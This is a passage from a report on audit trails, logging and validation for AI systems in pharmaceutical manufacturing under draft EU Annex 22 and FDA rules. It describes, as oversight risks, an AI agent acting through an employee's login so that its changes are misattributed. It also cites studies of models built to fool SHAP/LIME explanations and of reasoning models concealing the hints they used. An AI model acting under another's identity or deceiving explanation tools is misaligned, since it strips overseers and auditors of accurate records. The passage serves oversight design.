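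The company would probably still have some record of what happened, because many plants have a historian, a database that stores temperatures, pressures and settings every few seconds. The historian would show that the setpoint fell from 58 to 56 °C at 10:42, but often not whether an operator, a model or a conventional controller moved it, or why. It may also be easier to alter than an audit trail. The draft annex explicitly bans users from editing audit trails, but its archiving clause requires companies to protect production data from changes only after the process is complete.

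The alarm log comes closer to what is needed, because the draft would require the system to log an alarm, which is a machine event, whether or not anyone responds. Regulators could write a similar clause for decisions by AI models. But the alarm log itself is of little help here, because the better the model keeps the temperature away from the limit, the fewer alarms there are to record.

### Whether other rules require the record

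The audit trail clauses do not mention a model's decisions, but a company would be unwise to delete those decisions, because several other US clauses require batch data regardless of who or what produced it. The FDA's 2018 guidance lists sections 211.68, 211.188 and 211.194 among the rules that create data-integrity duties.

Section 211.188 requires each batch record to include "complete information relating to the production and control of each batch". The eCFR text lists in-process control results and the actual yield. If a model rejects 900 of 40,000 vials, the yield will be lower, and the record has to account for that. It is less clear whether "complete information" includes the model's decision on each vial.

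A company that wanted to keep fewer records could cite the FDA policy guide on computerised production, which calls for recorded checks only at the first, branching and last steps. An inspector could reply that a machine sorting vials into good and bad reaches a branching step with every vial. The guide is also weak authority for modern AI because it predates the FDA's 2008 change to the underlying rule.

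Section 211.68 requires companies to check a computer's input and output for accuracy. The FDA refused petitions to relax this requirement for validated systems, explaining in *CPG Sec. 425.400 Computerized Drug Processing; Input/Output Checking* (1987) that insufficient checks had led to several recalls. It also accepted that companies do not have to check everything, and that the amount of checking depends on the system's complexity and built-in controls. Nobody can check an output that the system has discarded, so the company needs to keep at least a sample of outputs, and a complex model would justify a larger sample.

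The same section requires a backup of data entered into the computer. Where automation eliminates certain data, such as the calculations in a laboratory analysis, the eCFR text lets the company keep a written record of the program and its validation data instead. A company could reasonably apply this exception to the thousands of intermediate numbers inside a static model. It can rerun the model's decision about a vial only if it has kept both the photograph of the vial and the exact version of the model, in which case it should get the same verdict.

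Section 211.194 covers laboratory records and is the strictest of the three because it requires "complete data derived from all tests". If an AI system counts bacterial colonies on a culture plate, the count is a test result, and the company must keep it even if a second count looks better. The requirement is harder to apply outside the laboratory, such as to a camera on a production line.

The draft EU text addresses this gap in clause 2.8, which is not about audit trails. Under that clause, replacing a manual operation with a computerised system should not reduce data integrity. If an operator's setpoint changes were always recorded with a name, an old value and a reason, and the model's changes have none of these, a company would struggle to show that data integrity had not fallen. The glossary also supports recording the model's changes, since its definition of an audit trail covers the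 creation, modification and deletion of records without mentioning users.

Draft Annex 22 would fill part of the gap. If a company tests a model less thoroughly because a person makes the decision using the model's input, clause 10.5 would require records of that person's review, as explained in Pharmaceutical Online's *What Europe's Draft Annex 22 Actually Asks Of Human Oversight Of AI*. The clause would not cover a model that acts alone.

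There is therefore a strong case for keeping a model's results, at least in summary, and enough data to check them. The case that current law requires a separate audit trail entry for every automated decision is much weaker. Companies still have a practical reason to record each decision, because section 211.192 requires them to investigate unexplained discrepancies, and a sudden rise in rejected vials is very difficult to explain without knowing which vials the model rejected and when.

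If the audit trail also recorded the model's 40,000 vial verdicts, a reviewer could easily miss Keller's change to the alarm limit, which would be one line among them. A separate, protected log for the model's decisions avoids this, as long as reviewers can search it and match its times to those in the main trail.

### When an AI agent uses a person's login

An audit trail can also record an automated decision under the wrong name. When an AI agent signs through an employee's account, it creates a false approval, and the trail also attributes its ordinary changes to that employee. If an agent raises the dryer's alarm limit through Keller's account, the entry shows her name, the old and new limits, and the correct time. The agent can also type a sensible reason when the system prompts for one. A reviewer would see nothing wrong, although Keller may not know that the limit has changed. Somebody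 could at least notice a missing entry, because the trail would not match the dryer's chart.

The draft annex would rule this arrangement out. Clause 11.1 requires every user to have a unique and personal account, and treats shared accounts as a violation of data integrity unless they are read-only. Clause 11.4 requires users to keep their passwords secret from all other users. Giving a password to an agent has the same effect on the record as giving it to a colleague, which is clearly the case these clauses were written for.

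Some of the usual security measures would not catch the agent. The draft requires systems to log users out after a period of inactivity, but an agent that keeps clicking would not trigger the logout. The draft also requires a log of when each user logs in and out. This would expose the agent if it worked while Keller was at home, but not if it worked during her shift. Section 11.10(h) of Part 11 is more useful because it requires companies to check, where appropriate, that data or instructions come from a valid source, such as a particular terminal. A company could use such a check to block commands that arrive under an operator's name from a server instead of the control room.

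Many companies already have service accounts, which let one piece of software log in to another. Giving the agent one of these is more honest than lending it Keller's login, but the account needs to belong to that agent only. If three agents and two IT technicians all use "svc_production", the trail shows little more than that an operator didn't make the change.

Even then, the account would be unique but not "personal", and section 11 of the draft has no guidance on how to treat software that acts as a user. Until regulators clarify this, a company could put a named employee in charge of each agent's account and record which version of the agent used it and when. The draft's principle of least privilege, that users should have no more access than their job requires, makes sense for agents too. For example, an agent that only needs to read temperatures should not be able to change an alarm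 limit.

Managers would also need to include these accounts in the regular access reviews that the draft requires. Someone usually checks an employee's account when the employee leaves, but an agent may stay connected long after its project has ended. If nobody is in charge of the account, its entries would be attributable only to software.

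## What an auditor needs from the record of an AI decision

When a company logs its model's decisions, a good way to choose what each entry should contain is to imagine someone investigating one decision months later, when the product has left the factory and nobody on the shift remembers the decision.

Suppose a hospital pharmacist finds a glass fragment in a vial. Four months earlier, a camera and a static model inspected that vial on a line running at 300 vials a minute and passed it. The auditor wants to know about one of the 144,000 decisions the line makes in an eight-hour shift.

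### The fields of a decision record

The auditor first has to find the right entry. The line inspects five vials a second, so a timestamp rounded to the nearest second would match five entries. Each entry needs its own sequence number. The vial also needs a unique mark that is still readable in the hospital. Without that mark, the auditor can find every decision about the batch but cannot tell which one concerns the vial with the glass in it.

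The other fields follow from the auditor's questions. Some contain a hash, a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if anyone changes the file.

| Auditor's question | What to record | Entry for the pharmacist's vial |
|---|---|---|
| Which decision was it? | Batch, vial code, sequence number, exact time | Batch 0512, vial 7K3-88213, decision 88,213, 14 May 2026, 10:54:02.6, UTC+2 |
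| What did the system see? | Camera and lighting settings, location and hash of the image | Camera 2, lighting setting 7, image 88213 and its hash |
| Which version ran? | Version and hash of the model, version of the image-processing software | Model 3.1 and its hash, image software 5.4 |
| What did it output? | Verdict and score | "Good", defect score 0.46 |
| Which limit applied? | The limit, and the approval that set it | Reject at 0.50 or above, change request 2026-031 |
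| What happened to the vial? | Command to the ejector, confirmation from a sensor | No ejection, vial counted at the exit |
| Who could have stopped it? | Person in control of the line, any override | R. Osei, authorised to stop the line, no override |
| Can the company reproduce it? | Computer and software setup on which the model ran | Inspection computer 2, setup 12 |
| Has anyone altered the record? | Hash of the previous entry and of this one | Two strings of 64 characters |

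The record needs separate fields for the model's verdict and what happened to the vial, because an ejector can jam. If the model rejected a vial that still reached the hospital, the company has a mechanical fault to investigate.

The limit matters most in this case because the vial scored 0.46, and the line would have ejected it if the limit had been 0.45. The auditor will want to know who chose 0.50 and on what evidence, which the model's output cannot show. *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models* (Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian, 2026) proposes recording approvals, waivers and the reasons for them alongside technical events, because organisations often leave them in email threads and informal documents. The proposal is for language models but works equally well for a camera. The change request number in the table should lead straight to the name of the person who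 chose the limit, the date and the test results that person had seen.

Nobody can veto a decision that takes a fifth of a second, but Osei could stop the line if the reject rate looked wrong, and the quality unit could hold the batch. Her name beside 144,000 decisions shows that she was in control, provided people logged their handovers, but it is no evidence that she reviewed any of the decisions. ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), a draft international standard on logging, has terms for the moments when a person takes over control of a system, releases it or passes it on. If the vial line logged these moments, the auditor could find out whether Osei was at the line at 10:54 or on a break.

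### What a plant can discard

At 1 KB each, the basic records for a shift take up 144 MB. A line that runs 250 shifts a year would produce 36 GB. Storing that much costs so little that a company would struggle to justify keeping only a sample.

Images are far larger. At 2 MB each, the images from a single line take up 288 GB per shift and 72 TB over a year of shifts, so a company may reasonably want to discard some of them.

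The manufacturer could start by saving the image the model received. Many inspection systems crop and shrink a photograph before the model analyses it. A greyscale image of 512 by 512 pixels takes up about 262 KB uncompressed, so a full shift would need 38 GB. The auditor could still rerun the model but could not check whether the cropping had cut off the part of the vial with the fragment. Ordinary photo compression is riskier because it changes the pixels slightly, and the model may give the compressed image a different score.

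The company could also keep only some of the images. Suppose the line rejects 0.5 percent of vials and another 1 percent pass with scores close to the limit:

| Images kept | Number per shift | Storage at 2 MB each |
|---|---|---|
| All rejected vials | 720 | 1.4 GB |
| All passed vials with scores close to the limit | 1,440 | 2.9 GB |
| A random 1 percent of the rest | 1,418 | 2.8 GB |
| Total | 3,578 | 7.2 GB |

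This plan cuts storage by more than 97 percent, and it would have kept the image of the pharmacist's vial because its score of 0.46 is close to the limit. But if the model had confidently given the vial a score of 0.03, there would be only a one in a hundred chance that the image was kept. The plan discards most of the images on which the model was confidently wrong, which are the ones an investigator would most like to see.

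The random sample is better suited to checking the line as a whole, but it has limits there too. If a person examines all 1,418 sampled images and finds no missed defects, the company can be 95 percent confident, by a standard statistical rule, that the true miss rate is below about 3 in 1,418. The 141,840 vials that the sample represents could still include up to about 300 defective vials that the line missed. A company that needs stronger evidence has to look at more images or test the line with vials known to be defective.

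A sensible compromise is to keep every image until the company has released the batch and closed any investigations into it, and then keep only the sample. Thirty shifts of full images take up 8.6 TB, which fits on one large hard drive. Software should select the images to delete, using a rule approved in advance, so that nobody can quietly remove an embarrassing one. The deletion also needs a log entry.

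The written justification matters as much as the rule. The ISO/IEC draft requires technical documentation to explain and justify the criteria for logging events, along with any constraints on storage and processing power. It also makes risk the basis for choosing what to log, so a lack of disk space would be a weak justification for deleting the images. The company should state which questions it will be unable to answer after deleting them, and why it considers that acceptable for this product.

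### How a hash chain exposes alterations

The auditor also needs to know whether anyone has rewritten the entry since May. GMP rules require secure audit trails but let the company choose the method, such as a hash chain.

A hash function turns any amount of data into a string of fixed length. The widely used SHA-256 produces 32 bytes, usually written as 64 characters. The same data always gives the same string, but changing a single digit gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to create different data with the same SHA-256 hash.

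A hash chain uses this function to tie each record to the one before it:

h(i) = H(h(i−1) || r(i))

Here r(i) is record number i, H is the hash function, and || joins two pieces of data end to end. To add record 88,213, the system takes the hash for record 88,212, attaches the new record and hashes the result. Each hash therefore depends on every earlier record in the shift. For the first record, the system uses an agreed starting value in place of the previous hash. The hashes add less than 5 MB to a shift's records.

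Suppose a manager hears about the complaint and changes the vial's score from 0.46 to 0.12. When the auditor recalculates the chain, the hash of entry 88,213 no longer matches, and neither do the hashes of the 55,787 entries after it. Deleting a record from the middle or swapping two records has the same effect.

A manager with full access to the system could recalculate all the later hashes too, which would take an ordinary computer about a second. To guard against this, the company has to keep a copy of the last hash somewhere the manager can't change it. It could print the hash in the batch record before the quality unit signs, or send it to an outside timestamping service every few minutes. The interval between copies matters because someone could rewrite any records made since the last copy without being caught. An auditor can also use the copy to detect whether anyone has cut records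 off the end of the chain.

The chain can also protect images if each record includes the hash of its image, because a swapped image would not match the recorded hash. The chain still works after the company discards the image, because the calculation uses only the hash.

A hash chain cannot detect an event that the system never logged. If someone switches off logging and runs 200 rejected vials past the camera again, the chain will still be intact but will have no record of those inspections. It also cannot detect data that was wrong before it was hashed. The system hashes a blurred image from a dirty lens the same way it hashes a sharp one, and if faulty software writes the wrong score before the hashing step, the chain will preserve that score.

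A mechanical counter at the entrance to the line should show the same number of vials as the log, and the vials passed and ejected should add up to that number. Sending known defective vials past the camera during the shift can reveal a dirty lens. Neither check requires cryptography, and for most factories both are probably more urgent than a hash chain.

Replacing software can break the hash chain even if nobody has tampered with the record. The hash depends on the record's exact characters, so it changes if a new database stores 0.46 as 0.460. The company should keep the original files, or check the old chain before migration and record the result.

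### Rerunning a static model

With the image, the model file and the software setup, the company can rerun the inspection while the auditor watches, and a static model should again give the vial 0.46. The consultation draft of PIC/S's *Annex 22* would restrict critical uses to models that give identical outputs for identical inputs.

Identical results are hard to achieve because computers round numbers at each step, and the order of a calculation can affect the answer. In the number format that most programs use, adding 0.1 and 0.2 and then 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while adding 0.2 and 0.3 and then 0.1 gives 0.6. A new graphics processor or software library may add numbers in a different order. The difference is usually tiny and matters only when a score is almost exactly at the limit. The company should still record the original setup, decide in advance how much difference it will accept,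 and rerun a set of stored images whenever it replaces the computer.

If the rerun gives 0.46, the auditor has good evidence that the logged model and image produced the logged score. If it gives 0.71, something in the record is wrong, perhaps the model version or the image. Neither result shows whether the vial was defective, so a person has to look at the image. If the fragment is visible, the model missed it. If it isn't, the fragment may have been hidden behind the label area or broken off after inspection.

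Stored scores also let the auditor investigate the limit without rerunning anything. The company can count the passed vials that scored between 0.45 and 0.50, which a limit of 0.45 would have ejected. The choice of 0.50 will be harder to defend if there are 40 such vials a shift than if there are 9,000.

### Recording a language-model agent

Suppose that the reject rate doubles one morning and the company asks an AI agent to find out why. An agent is a language model that carries out a task in several steps, using tools such as a database search. This one reads the line's temperature and vibration data, searches the maintenance records and drafts a deviation report that attributes the rejects to a failing lamp. A month later, an auditor asks how the agent reached that conclusion.

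Running the agent again may not reproduce its decision. A language model writes by repeatedly choosing the next word or part of a word, usually with some randomness, and turning the randomness off doesn't guarantee the same answer. In *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025), Horace He of the AI company Thinking Machines Lab reports that 1,000 runs of one prompt with the randomness off produced 80 different answers. The server was grouping requests into batches of varying size, which changed the order of its calculations. This could change a single word, and the text after it then differed too. When the lab made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 answers matched.

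A company that runs its own model could use the same fix, but it would not be enough for an agent, because the data the agent can search also changes. Technicians have since added a month of maintenance records, which the search would now find. If the company uses a supplier's online model, the supplier may have replaced it. A small difference in an early step can also lead the agent to search a different database.

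The company therefore has to store what happened, so that the auditor can replay the steps without running the agent again. For the deviation report, this means keeping:

- the user's request and all standing instructions, in the version used that day;
- the exact model version and its settings;
- each search or other tool use, with the full result that came back;
- the identity of the agent, its access rights and any other agent it passed work to;
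- the draft, the changes that people made to it, and the name of the person who approved it.

An auditor needs a saved copy of the tool results the agent received, because a link to the maintenance database would show only today's records. These results are easy to overlook because they seem to exist elsewhere already.

Ojewale and colleagues work out a similar list from an invented case in which a bank's chatbot recommends an unsuitable mortgage. The investigators look for the model version, the prompt templates, the settings that controlled the chatbot's answers, and the approvals for its release, including any emergency fixes. In a second invented case, an AI assistant drafts doctors' notes and patients' follow-up appointments are delayed. The investigators there also need to know how often doctors accepted a draft with minimal changes. A drug company would benefit from the same figure,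 since a quality manager who approves 200 AI-written deviation reports without changing a word may not be reading them.

In the paper's design, small programs send events from each part of the system to a store where users can add entries but not change them, and auditors search the store through an interface. The record covers the whole life of a model, from its training data to its use. Several organisations can each hold part of it, which would suit a drug company that buys its model from a supplier. The paper includes a working Python library, which is some evidence that the design is practical. Its cases are hypothetical, however, and don't show that real auditors would reach better conclusions with the design.

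Agents that pass work to other agents are harder to record. In *Who Governs the Machine?*, Kurtz and Krawiecka (2026) point out that each handover can leave a gap in accountability. They also warn that a series of individually authorised steps can have a result that nobody authorised. For example, an agent might have permission to read reject data, edit a draft and close low-risk deviations, and the combination could let it close an investigation that a person should have seen. Every step of a task needs the same task number in the log so that an auditor can follow the whole sequence.

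There is wide agreement that AI agents should leave records. Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues (2026) include auditability and traceable identity among ten principles for managing the risks of agents. Their report is a companion to the Singapore Consensus, a statement of research priorities with more than 100 contributors. They add that some practices are much more mature than others, and that systems of several agents are still an area of research. A factory that wants reliable records today would do better to use one agent with a few tools.

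Draft Annex 22 avoids many of these problems by excluding language models from critical GMP uses, but that may change. The 2025 consultation showed support for allowing them, and the European Medicines Agency (EMA) is reassessing the exclusion, according to GMP Publishing's *Annex 22*. EMA gathered expert evidence for the new text at a workshop on 30 June and 1 July 2026. If the final version allows language models in critical uses, it will need a test of reliability other than identical outputs, and stored transcripts would be an obvious part of that test.

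### Confidence scores and explanations

Draft Annex 22 would require more detailed records during testing than in production. Under clause 8.1, the system should record which features of the test data contributed to a decision, such as a rejection. Under clause 9.1, it should log the model's confidence score for each test result where applicable. Section 10, which covers routine operation, contains no general duty to record either. Under that section, companies should monitor the model's performance, check whether its inputs are drifting, and in some cases keep records of human review. A company could therefore log the confidence scores for 5,000 test vials and then discard the scores for all 144,000 vials in each production shift.

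The line already calculates each score to compare it with the limit, and storing them all takes only about 1 MB a shift. Keeping the scores also makes the required monitoring much easier. If the average score of passed vials rises from 0.05 to 0.12 over a month, the lens may be getting dirty. But a defect score of 0.46 means a 46 percent chance of a defect only if the company has checked the scores against vials whose condition it knows.

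Explanations of individual decisions are more expensive and harder to interpret. One of the techniques that PIC/S names is SHAP, which divides a model's score among the features of the input. It uses Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing the winnings of a team among its members. The share of feature i is

φ(i) = Σ [|S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n!] × [v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)]

where n is the number of features, S is a group of features that leaves out i, |S| is the size of that group, and v(S) is the model's score when it has only the features in S. The sum runs over all such groups. In effect, the method adds the features one at a time in every possible order and averages the change in score when feature i arrives.

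Suppose the pharmacist's vial had just two features, a bright speck and a shadow near the stopper. The model gives a typical vial a score of 0.05. With only the speck the score is 0.35, with only the shadow it is 0.10, and with both it is 0.46. The speck adds 0.30 if it is added first and 0.36 if it is added second, so its share is the average, 0.33. The shadow's share is 0.08 by the same method. The two shares add up to 0.41, which is the difference between this vial's score and the typical one.

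This shows the auditor that the speck raised the score much more than the shadow did. It doesn't show whether the speck was glass or a reflection, or whether 0.50 was a good limit. The result also depends on what counts as a typical vial and on how the software removes a feature. To remove a speck from a photograph, the software has to paint over it, and the model may give an odd score to an image unlike any in its training data. An image divided into 20 regions also has more than a million possible groups of regions, so the software usually tests only some of them and can give slightly different explanations on different runs.

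A more serious weakness is that a model can be built to fool explanation software. Slack and colleagues, in *Fooling LIME and SHAP* (2020), built models that made decisions based on race but ignored race when they detected the artificial inputs that such software uses. The explanations often pointed to a harmless feature instead. This takes deliberate deception, so it is unlikely in an ordinary inspection model, but a drug company can't rely on SHAP alone to check a supplier's model.

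Heat maps, another technique named in clause 8.1, can mislead without anyone intending it. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues replaced the learned parameters of image models with random numbers. Some methods still produced nearly the same heat maps, because they were mostly tracing edges in the picture. On a vial line, such a map would outline the glass and look convincing even if the model was useless. A company can repeat this test on its own model before trusting the maps.

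A language model's explanation of its own work deserves similar caution. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Chen and colleagues at Anthropic put hints in test questions and checked whether models that used a hint mentioned it in their written reasoning. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hints it used about 25 percent of the time. Newer models may do better, but an auditor should still check the agent's stated reason for blaming the lamp against the maintenance records.

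Explanations are most useful in testing, as the draft annex proposes. If the maps show that a model rejects vials because of a scratch on the conveyor, engineers can fix the problem before the model goes into use. Calculating explanations for every vial in production would be excessive. If each one takes 1,000 runs of the model, the line would need 5,000 extra runs a second. With a static model, the company can calculate the explanation later for any vial whose image it has kept, which is another reason to be careful about deleting images.

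### The draft standards for AI logs

The draft ISO/IEC standard on AI logging, number 24970, could eventually give companies a common format. It describes a typical log entry as a timestamp, a source, a code for the type of event, the data and a severity label. Events that could trigger an entry include software errors, unusual inputs, signs of drift and human intervention. The model version and the reject limit would fit in the data part.

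The draft leaves much of the decision about which events to log to the company's own risk assessment. According to its introduction, developers cannot fully know what is important to log until the system is running. This is realistic, but it means two companies with identical vial lines could follow the standard and keep quite different records.

Factories usually give too little attention to its requirement that the company document what happens when logging fails, for example because the memory is full. A line that produces 288 GB of images a shift will eventually have this problem. Stopping the line loses production, but it is easier to defend to an inspector than passing vials without a record. It is much better to make that decision before the disk fills up.

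The standard's status is slightly unclear. *Two standards, one architecture* (Smith, 2026) reported that it had reached the final draft stage by June 2026. ISO's list of standards published in July (ISO, 2026) did not include it. The project page of the German standards body, *Artificial intelligence* (DIN, 2026), cites it as "ISO/IEC 24970:2026", which suggests that the international version has come out since or is about to, but still describes the European version as a final draft. Companies should check ISO's catalogue before quoting clause numbers, since the 2025 text may have changed.

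A companion European draft, CEN's *AI trustworthiness framework* (2026), links logging to the EU's AI Act and went out for comment in May 2026. It defines traceability, for the Act's purposes, as the ability to reconstruct "a sufficient account of how the system was functioning" from the logs. An authority or the provider must be able to use that account to verify that the system matched the version placed on the market and stayed within its intended purpose. This requires less detail than answering the pharmacist's complaint would. A log could meet the definition by showing that model 3.1 was inspecting the right kind of vial on 14 May, without recording that this vial scored 0.46 or that the limit was 0.50.

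## Approving a model and controlling its changes

Human inspectors judge each vial, but with a model, most of the human judgment happens earlier, when somebody approves it. A line that runs 250 shifts a year and inspects 144,000 vials a shift makes 36 million decisions a year under that one approval. Nobody will look at most of them, so the person who signs needs to know how strong the evidence for the model is and which later changes would make that evidence out of date.

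Draft Annex 22, which is not yet binding, is the most detailed official text on this kind of approval. It covers static models in "critical" uses, those with a direct impact on patient safety, product quality or data integrity. *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP* (Drapeau, 2026) reports that inspectors from the European Medicines Agency (EMA) wrote the draft with PIC/S, and that the FDA and the UK medicines regulator observed the drafting.

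### Describing the model's job

Under clause 3.1, the company first writes down exactly what the model is for. The description has to cover every kind of input the model will receive, including rare ones, and the ways an input could be wrong or biased. For a vial camera, that means vial sizes, stopper colours, lighting and each type of defect. Someone who knows the production process well is responsible for making the description adequate, and someone must approve it before testing starts.

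A consultant writing in Pharmaceutical Online describes a European drug company that used an AI tool to read deviation reports and propose a risk level for each. The tool was trained on data from a site that made sterile products, but the company also used it at a packaging site. It relied on words from its training data, such as "sterile", and when they were missing it rated deviations low or medium, including some that should have been rated high. A description of intended use that named the sterile site would have shown that the packaging site was out of scope. The company now requires a formal change and an assessment before anyone uses the tool at a site that was not covered in its training data.

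Clause 3.2 then calls for dividing the inputs into subgroups where this makes sense, for example by site, equipment, material, or type and severity of defect. An average can hide poor results in a small subgroup. If the packaging site had produced only 5 percent of the deviations, the tool could have been wrong about every one of those and still been 95 percent accurate overall.

### Setting the pass mark

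The company next chooses how to measure the model's performance and what result is good enough. The process expert is also responsible for these acceptance criteria, and somebody must again approve them before the test. Otherwise people might be tempted to choose criteria that fit the results.

Suppose the company tests its camera on 300 defective vials and 10,000 good ones:

| | Model rejects | Model passes |
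|---|---|---|
| Defective vials | 297 | 3 |
| Good vials | 50 | 9,950 |

This table is a confusion matrix, one of the measures the draft suggests. The model catches 99 percent of defective vials (its sensitivity) and passes 99.5 percent of good ones (its specificity). Of the vials it rejects, 86 percent are defective (its precision). Overall, 99.5 percent of its verdicts are right (its accuracy).

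Precision and accuracy depend heavily on the mix of vials in the test. In a real shift, only 144 of 144,000 vials might be defective. The same model would catch about 143 of them and reject about 719 good ones, so its precision would fall to 17 percent. A model that passed every vial in that shift would be 99.9 percent accurate. An approver should therefore look for separate limits on sensitivity and specificity, and be suspicious of a report that gives only accuracy.

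Under Clause 4.3, headed "No decrease", the company may not choose a pass mark below what the existing process achieves. The company therefore needs to know how well its inspectors do the job today. Drapeau, a consultant who advises drug companies on AI, writes that most organisations have never measured this. One way to measure it is to mix known defective vials into the inspectors' normal work without telling them which ones they are.

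In its comments on the draft, the International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering objected that AI may change a process so much that a direct comparison is impossible (ISPE, 2025). The objection is fair, because a model that checks every vial might replace a laboratory test on twenty of them, and the two would have no common error rate. But dropping the comparison would remove a useful protection for patients. The industry federation IFPMA complains that regulators may hold digital systems to a higher standard than people, and wants companies to measure human performance so that the same standard applies to both (*Artificial intelligence in pharmaceutical manufacturing*, 2026). Clause 4.3 requires that measurement.

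The clause does not specify whether the rule applies to each subgroup. A model could find fewer glass fragments than the inspectors but still outperform them overall by finding more scratches. Since clause 4.2 allows different criteria for different subgroups, the process expert can prevent this by setting a separate minimum for each defect that could hurt a patient.

### Keeping the test data separate

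A test is convincing only if the developers could not have fitted the model to the test data. Clause 6.1 therefore bars the use of test data to develop, train or tune the model. The company can collect the test data after the model is finished or set some aside before training begins. If it sets data aside, the developers must never have had access to them, a log must record who opens them, and no copies may exist elsewhere. In a firm too small to keep its staff apart, someone who may have seen the test data can work on training only alongside a colleague who has not.

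The company must also record how many times it has used the test data. A model that misses 1 percent of defects has about a 5 percent chance of catching all 300 defects in a test by luck. If the company tests 20 such versions and their results are independent, the chance that at least one gets a perfect score is about 63 percent. An approver who sees only that score would think the model is better than it is.

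ISPE accepted the principle of independence but wanted to delete the details of how to achieve it, arguing that they may be very difficult to apply in practice. Some probably are, but keeping a record of previous uses takes little effort, and without one nobody can tell how many earlier attempts there were.

Experts, validated equipment or laboratory tests should confirm which test vials are defective. The company must justify leaving out any data or departing from the approved test plan. Before approving the results, someone has to review which features the model relied on.

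### Who approves what

The draft makes the process expert responsible for the content of two documents but does not specify who approves them. Pharmaceutical Online reads clause 4.2 as making the expert the approver of the acceptance criteria, but the wording does not establish this. ISPE also asked for a definition of who counts as an expert. A company has to fill these gaps in its own procedures, and the last column below shows one reasonable way to do so.

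| Step | Role named in the draft | Possible approver |
|---|---|---|
| Description of intended use (3.1) | Process expert is responsible for its adequacy | Head of production and the quality unit |
| Acceptance criteria (4.2) | Process expert is responsible for defining them | Quality unit |
| Test plan (7.2) | Process expert helps to develop it | Quality unit, with advice from a statistician |
| Supplier's documents (2.2) | The drug company reviews them | Quality unit |
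| Test results and review of features (7.3, 8.2) | None | Process expert and quality unit |
| Decision not to retest after a change (10.1) | None | Quality unit |

Giving the quality unit the final signature also fits its role under section 211.22 in the US. The data scientist who built the model should explain the results, but someone else should accept them.

### How many defects a test needs

Clause 5.2 requires enough test data for "adequate statistical confidence" and gives no number. The arithmetic is simple when the model misses nothing. If its true miss rate is p, and the test defects are independent of each other, the chance of catching all n of them is

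(1 − p)ⁿ

The 95 percent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 percent. Any higher miss rate would make a perfect score even less likely. Solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 gives

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. The approximation works well above about 30 defects.

| Defects tested, none missed | 95% upper bound on the miss rate |
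|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each miss raises the upper bound on the miss rate. With one miss in 300 defects, the bound rises to about 1.6 percent, and the company would need about 475 defects with only one miss to bring it down to 1 percent. The camera that missed 3 of 300 has a measured miss rate of 1 percent but an upper bound of about 2.6 percent, so an approver who wants confidence that the rate is below 1 percent should reject it.

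Showing a low miss rate for each defect type takes many more test defects than showing it overall. If a test uses 50 defects of each of six types and the model catches all 300, the company can claim a miss rate of at most 1 percent for that particular mix, but for a single type such as glass fragments it can claim only 5.8 percent. Supporting the 1 percent claim for every type takes 1,800 defects.

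Rare defects are also hard to find. If one vial in 100,000 contains glass, about 1.4 of them pass through the line each shift. Collecting 300 would take ten months, and collecting 3,000 more than eight years. Companies therefore usually have to make defective vials on purpose. These may be easier to spot than natural ones, so the process expert needs to check that they look realistic. Photographing 30 vials from ten angles can't replace collecting 300 vials, because the pictures are not independent. The draft also advises against using generative AI to create test data.

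Whether a miss rate of 5.8 percent is acceptable depends on how many patients it would affect. If one vial in 100,000 contains glass, the line would receive 360 such vials a year. A miss rate of 1 percent would let through about 4 of them, and 5.8 percent about 21. A quality manager can judge these counts much more easily than a percentage, and they belong in the document she signs.

Under the "no decrease" rule, the amount of testing a model needs depends on how well the current inspection performs. If inspectors miss 10 percent of glass fragments, a test in which the model catches all 30 fragments is just enough evidence to replace the inspectors. To replace an older machine that misses 0.1 percent, the model would have to catch all of 3,000 fragments. The easiest models to approve may therefore be those that replace the worst inspections.

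### When a change needs a new test

Before the model goes into use, clause 10.1 would put it under change control, along with the system around it and the whole process it serves. The company must document every change, including changes to the objects the model looks at, and decide whether to test again. It must fully justify a decision not to. The draft does not list the changes that require a new test, but its logic leads to something like this:

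| Change | Effect on the old evidence | Reasonable response |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new images | The parameters are different, so this is a new model | Full test on unseen defects, new approval |
| New camera | The same model receives different images | Photograph the stored test vials again, retest, new approval |
| New stopper colour | Some inputs fall outside the description | Extend the description, test the new subgroup, new approval |
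| Reject limit moved from 0.50 to 0.45 | Same scores, different verdicts | Recalculate sensitivity and specificity, new approval of the limit |
| Identical replacement lamp | Probably little | Run known defective vials, sign the reason for not retesting |
| Supplier updates an online model | The company may not know what changed | Keep the old version until the new one passes a full test |

The company cannot test a new camera with the old test images, because the old camera took them. It needs the vials to take new images, which is a good reason to follow clause 7.4 and keep physical test objects where relevant. If engineers set the reject limit to 0.45 because it gives the best result on the test data, they have tuned the model on those data and need new defects to test it.

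Unannounced supplier updates are the most difficult case. Clause 10.2 requires measures to detect unauthorised changes. A company that holds the model file can compare its hash every morning, but it has no file to check if the model runs on the supplier's servers. Drapeau points out that the supplier can also change the standing instructions, safety filters or supporting infrastructure, and argues that a change-control trigger the company cannot observe provides little control.

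The company can partly protect itself against unannounced updates by sending the model the same 200 reference cases every day and comparing the answers. If the model is deterministic, a different answer is a clear warning that something has changed. Even if all 200 answers match, the answers to up to 1.5 percent of similar cases could still have changed, according to the 3/n rule. The check is therefore more useful as a backup to a contract that forbids unannounced updates than as a substitute for one.

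A model's performance can also get worse when nobody changes anything, because lenses get dirty and lamps fade. Clauses 10.3 and 10.4 require regular monitoring of the model's performance and of drift in its inputs. Brightness and average scores are easy to track, but sensitivity is harder because a defective vial that the model passes looks like any other passed vial. To measure it, the company has to send vials with known defects through the line.

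Suppose an inspection line is tested with 20 known defective parts a day. At its normal sensitivity of 99 percent, it will miss at least one of them on 18 percent of days. That rises to 46 percent of days if sensitivity slips to 97 percent, and to 99 percent of days if it falls to 80 percent. Because a single day's results can't reliably reveal a small drop, staff need to add up the results over several weeks, and someone should decide in advance how many misses will stop the line.

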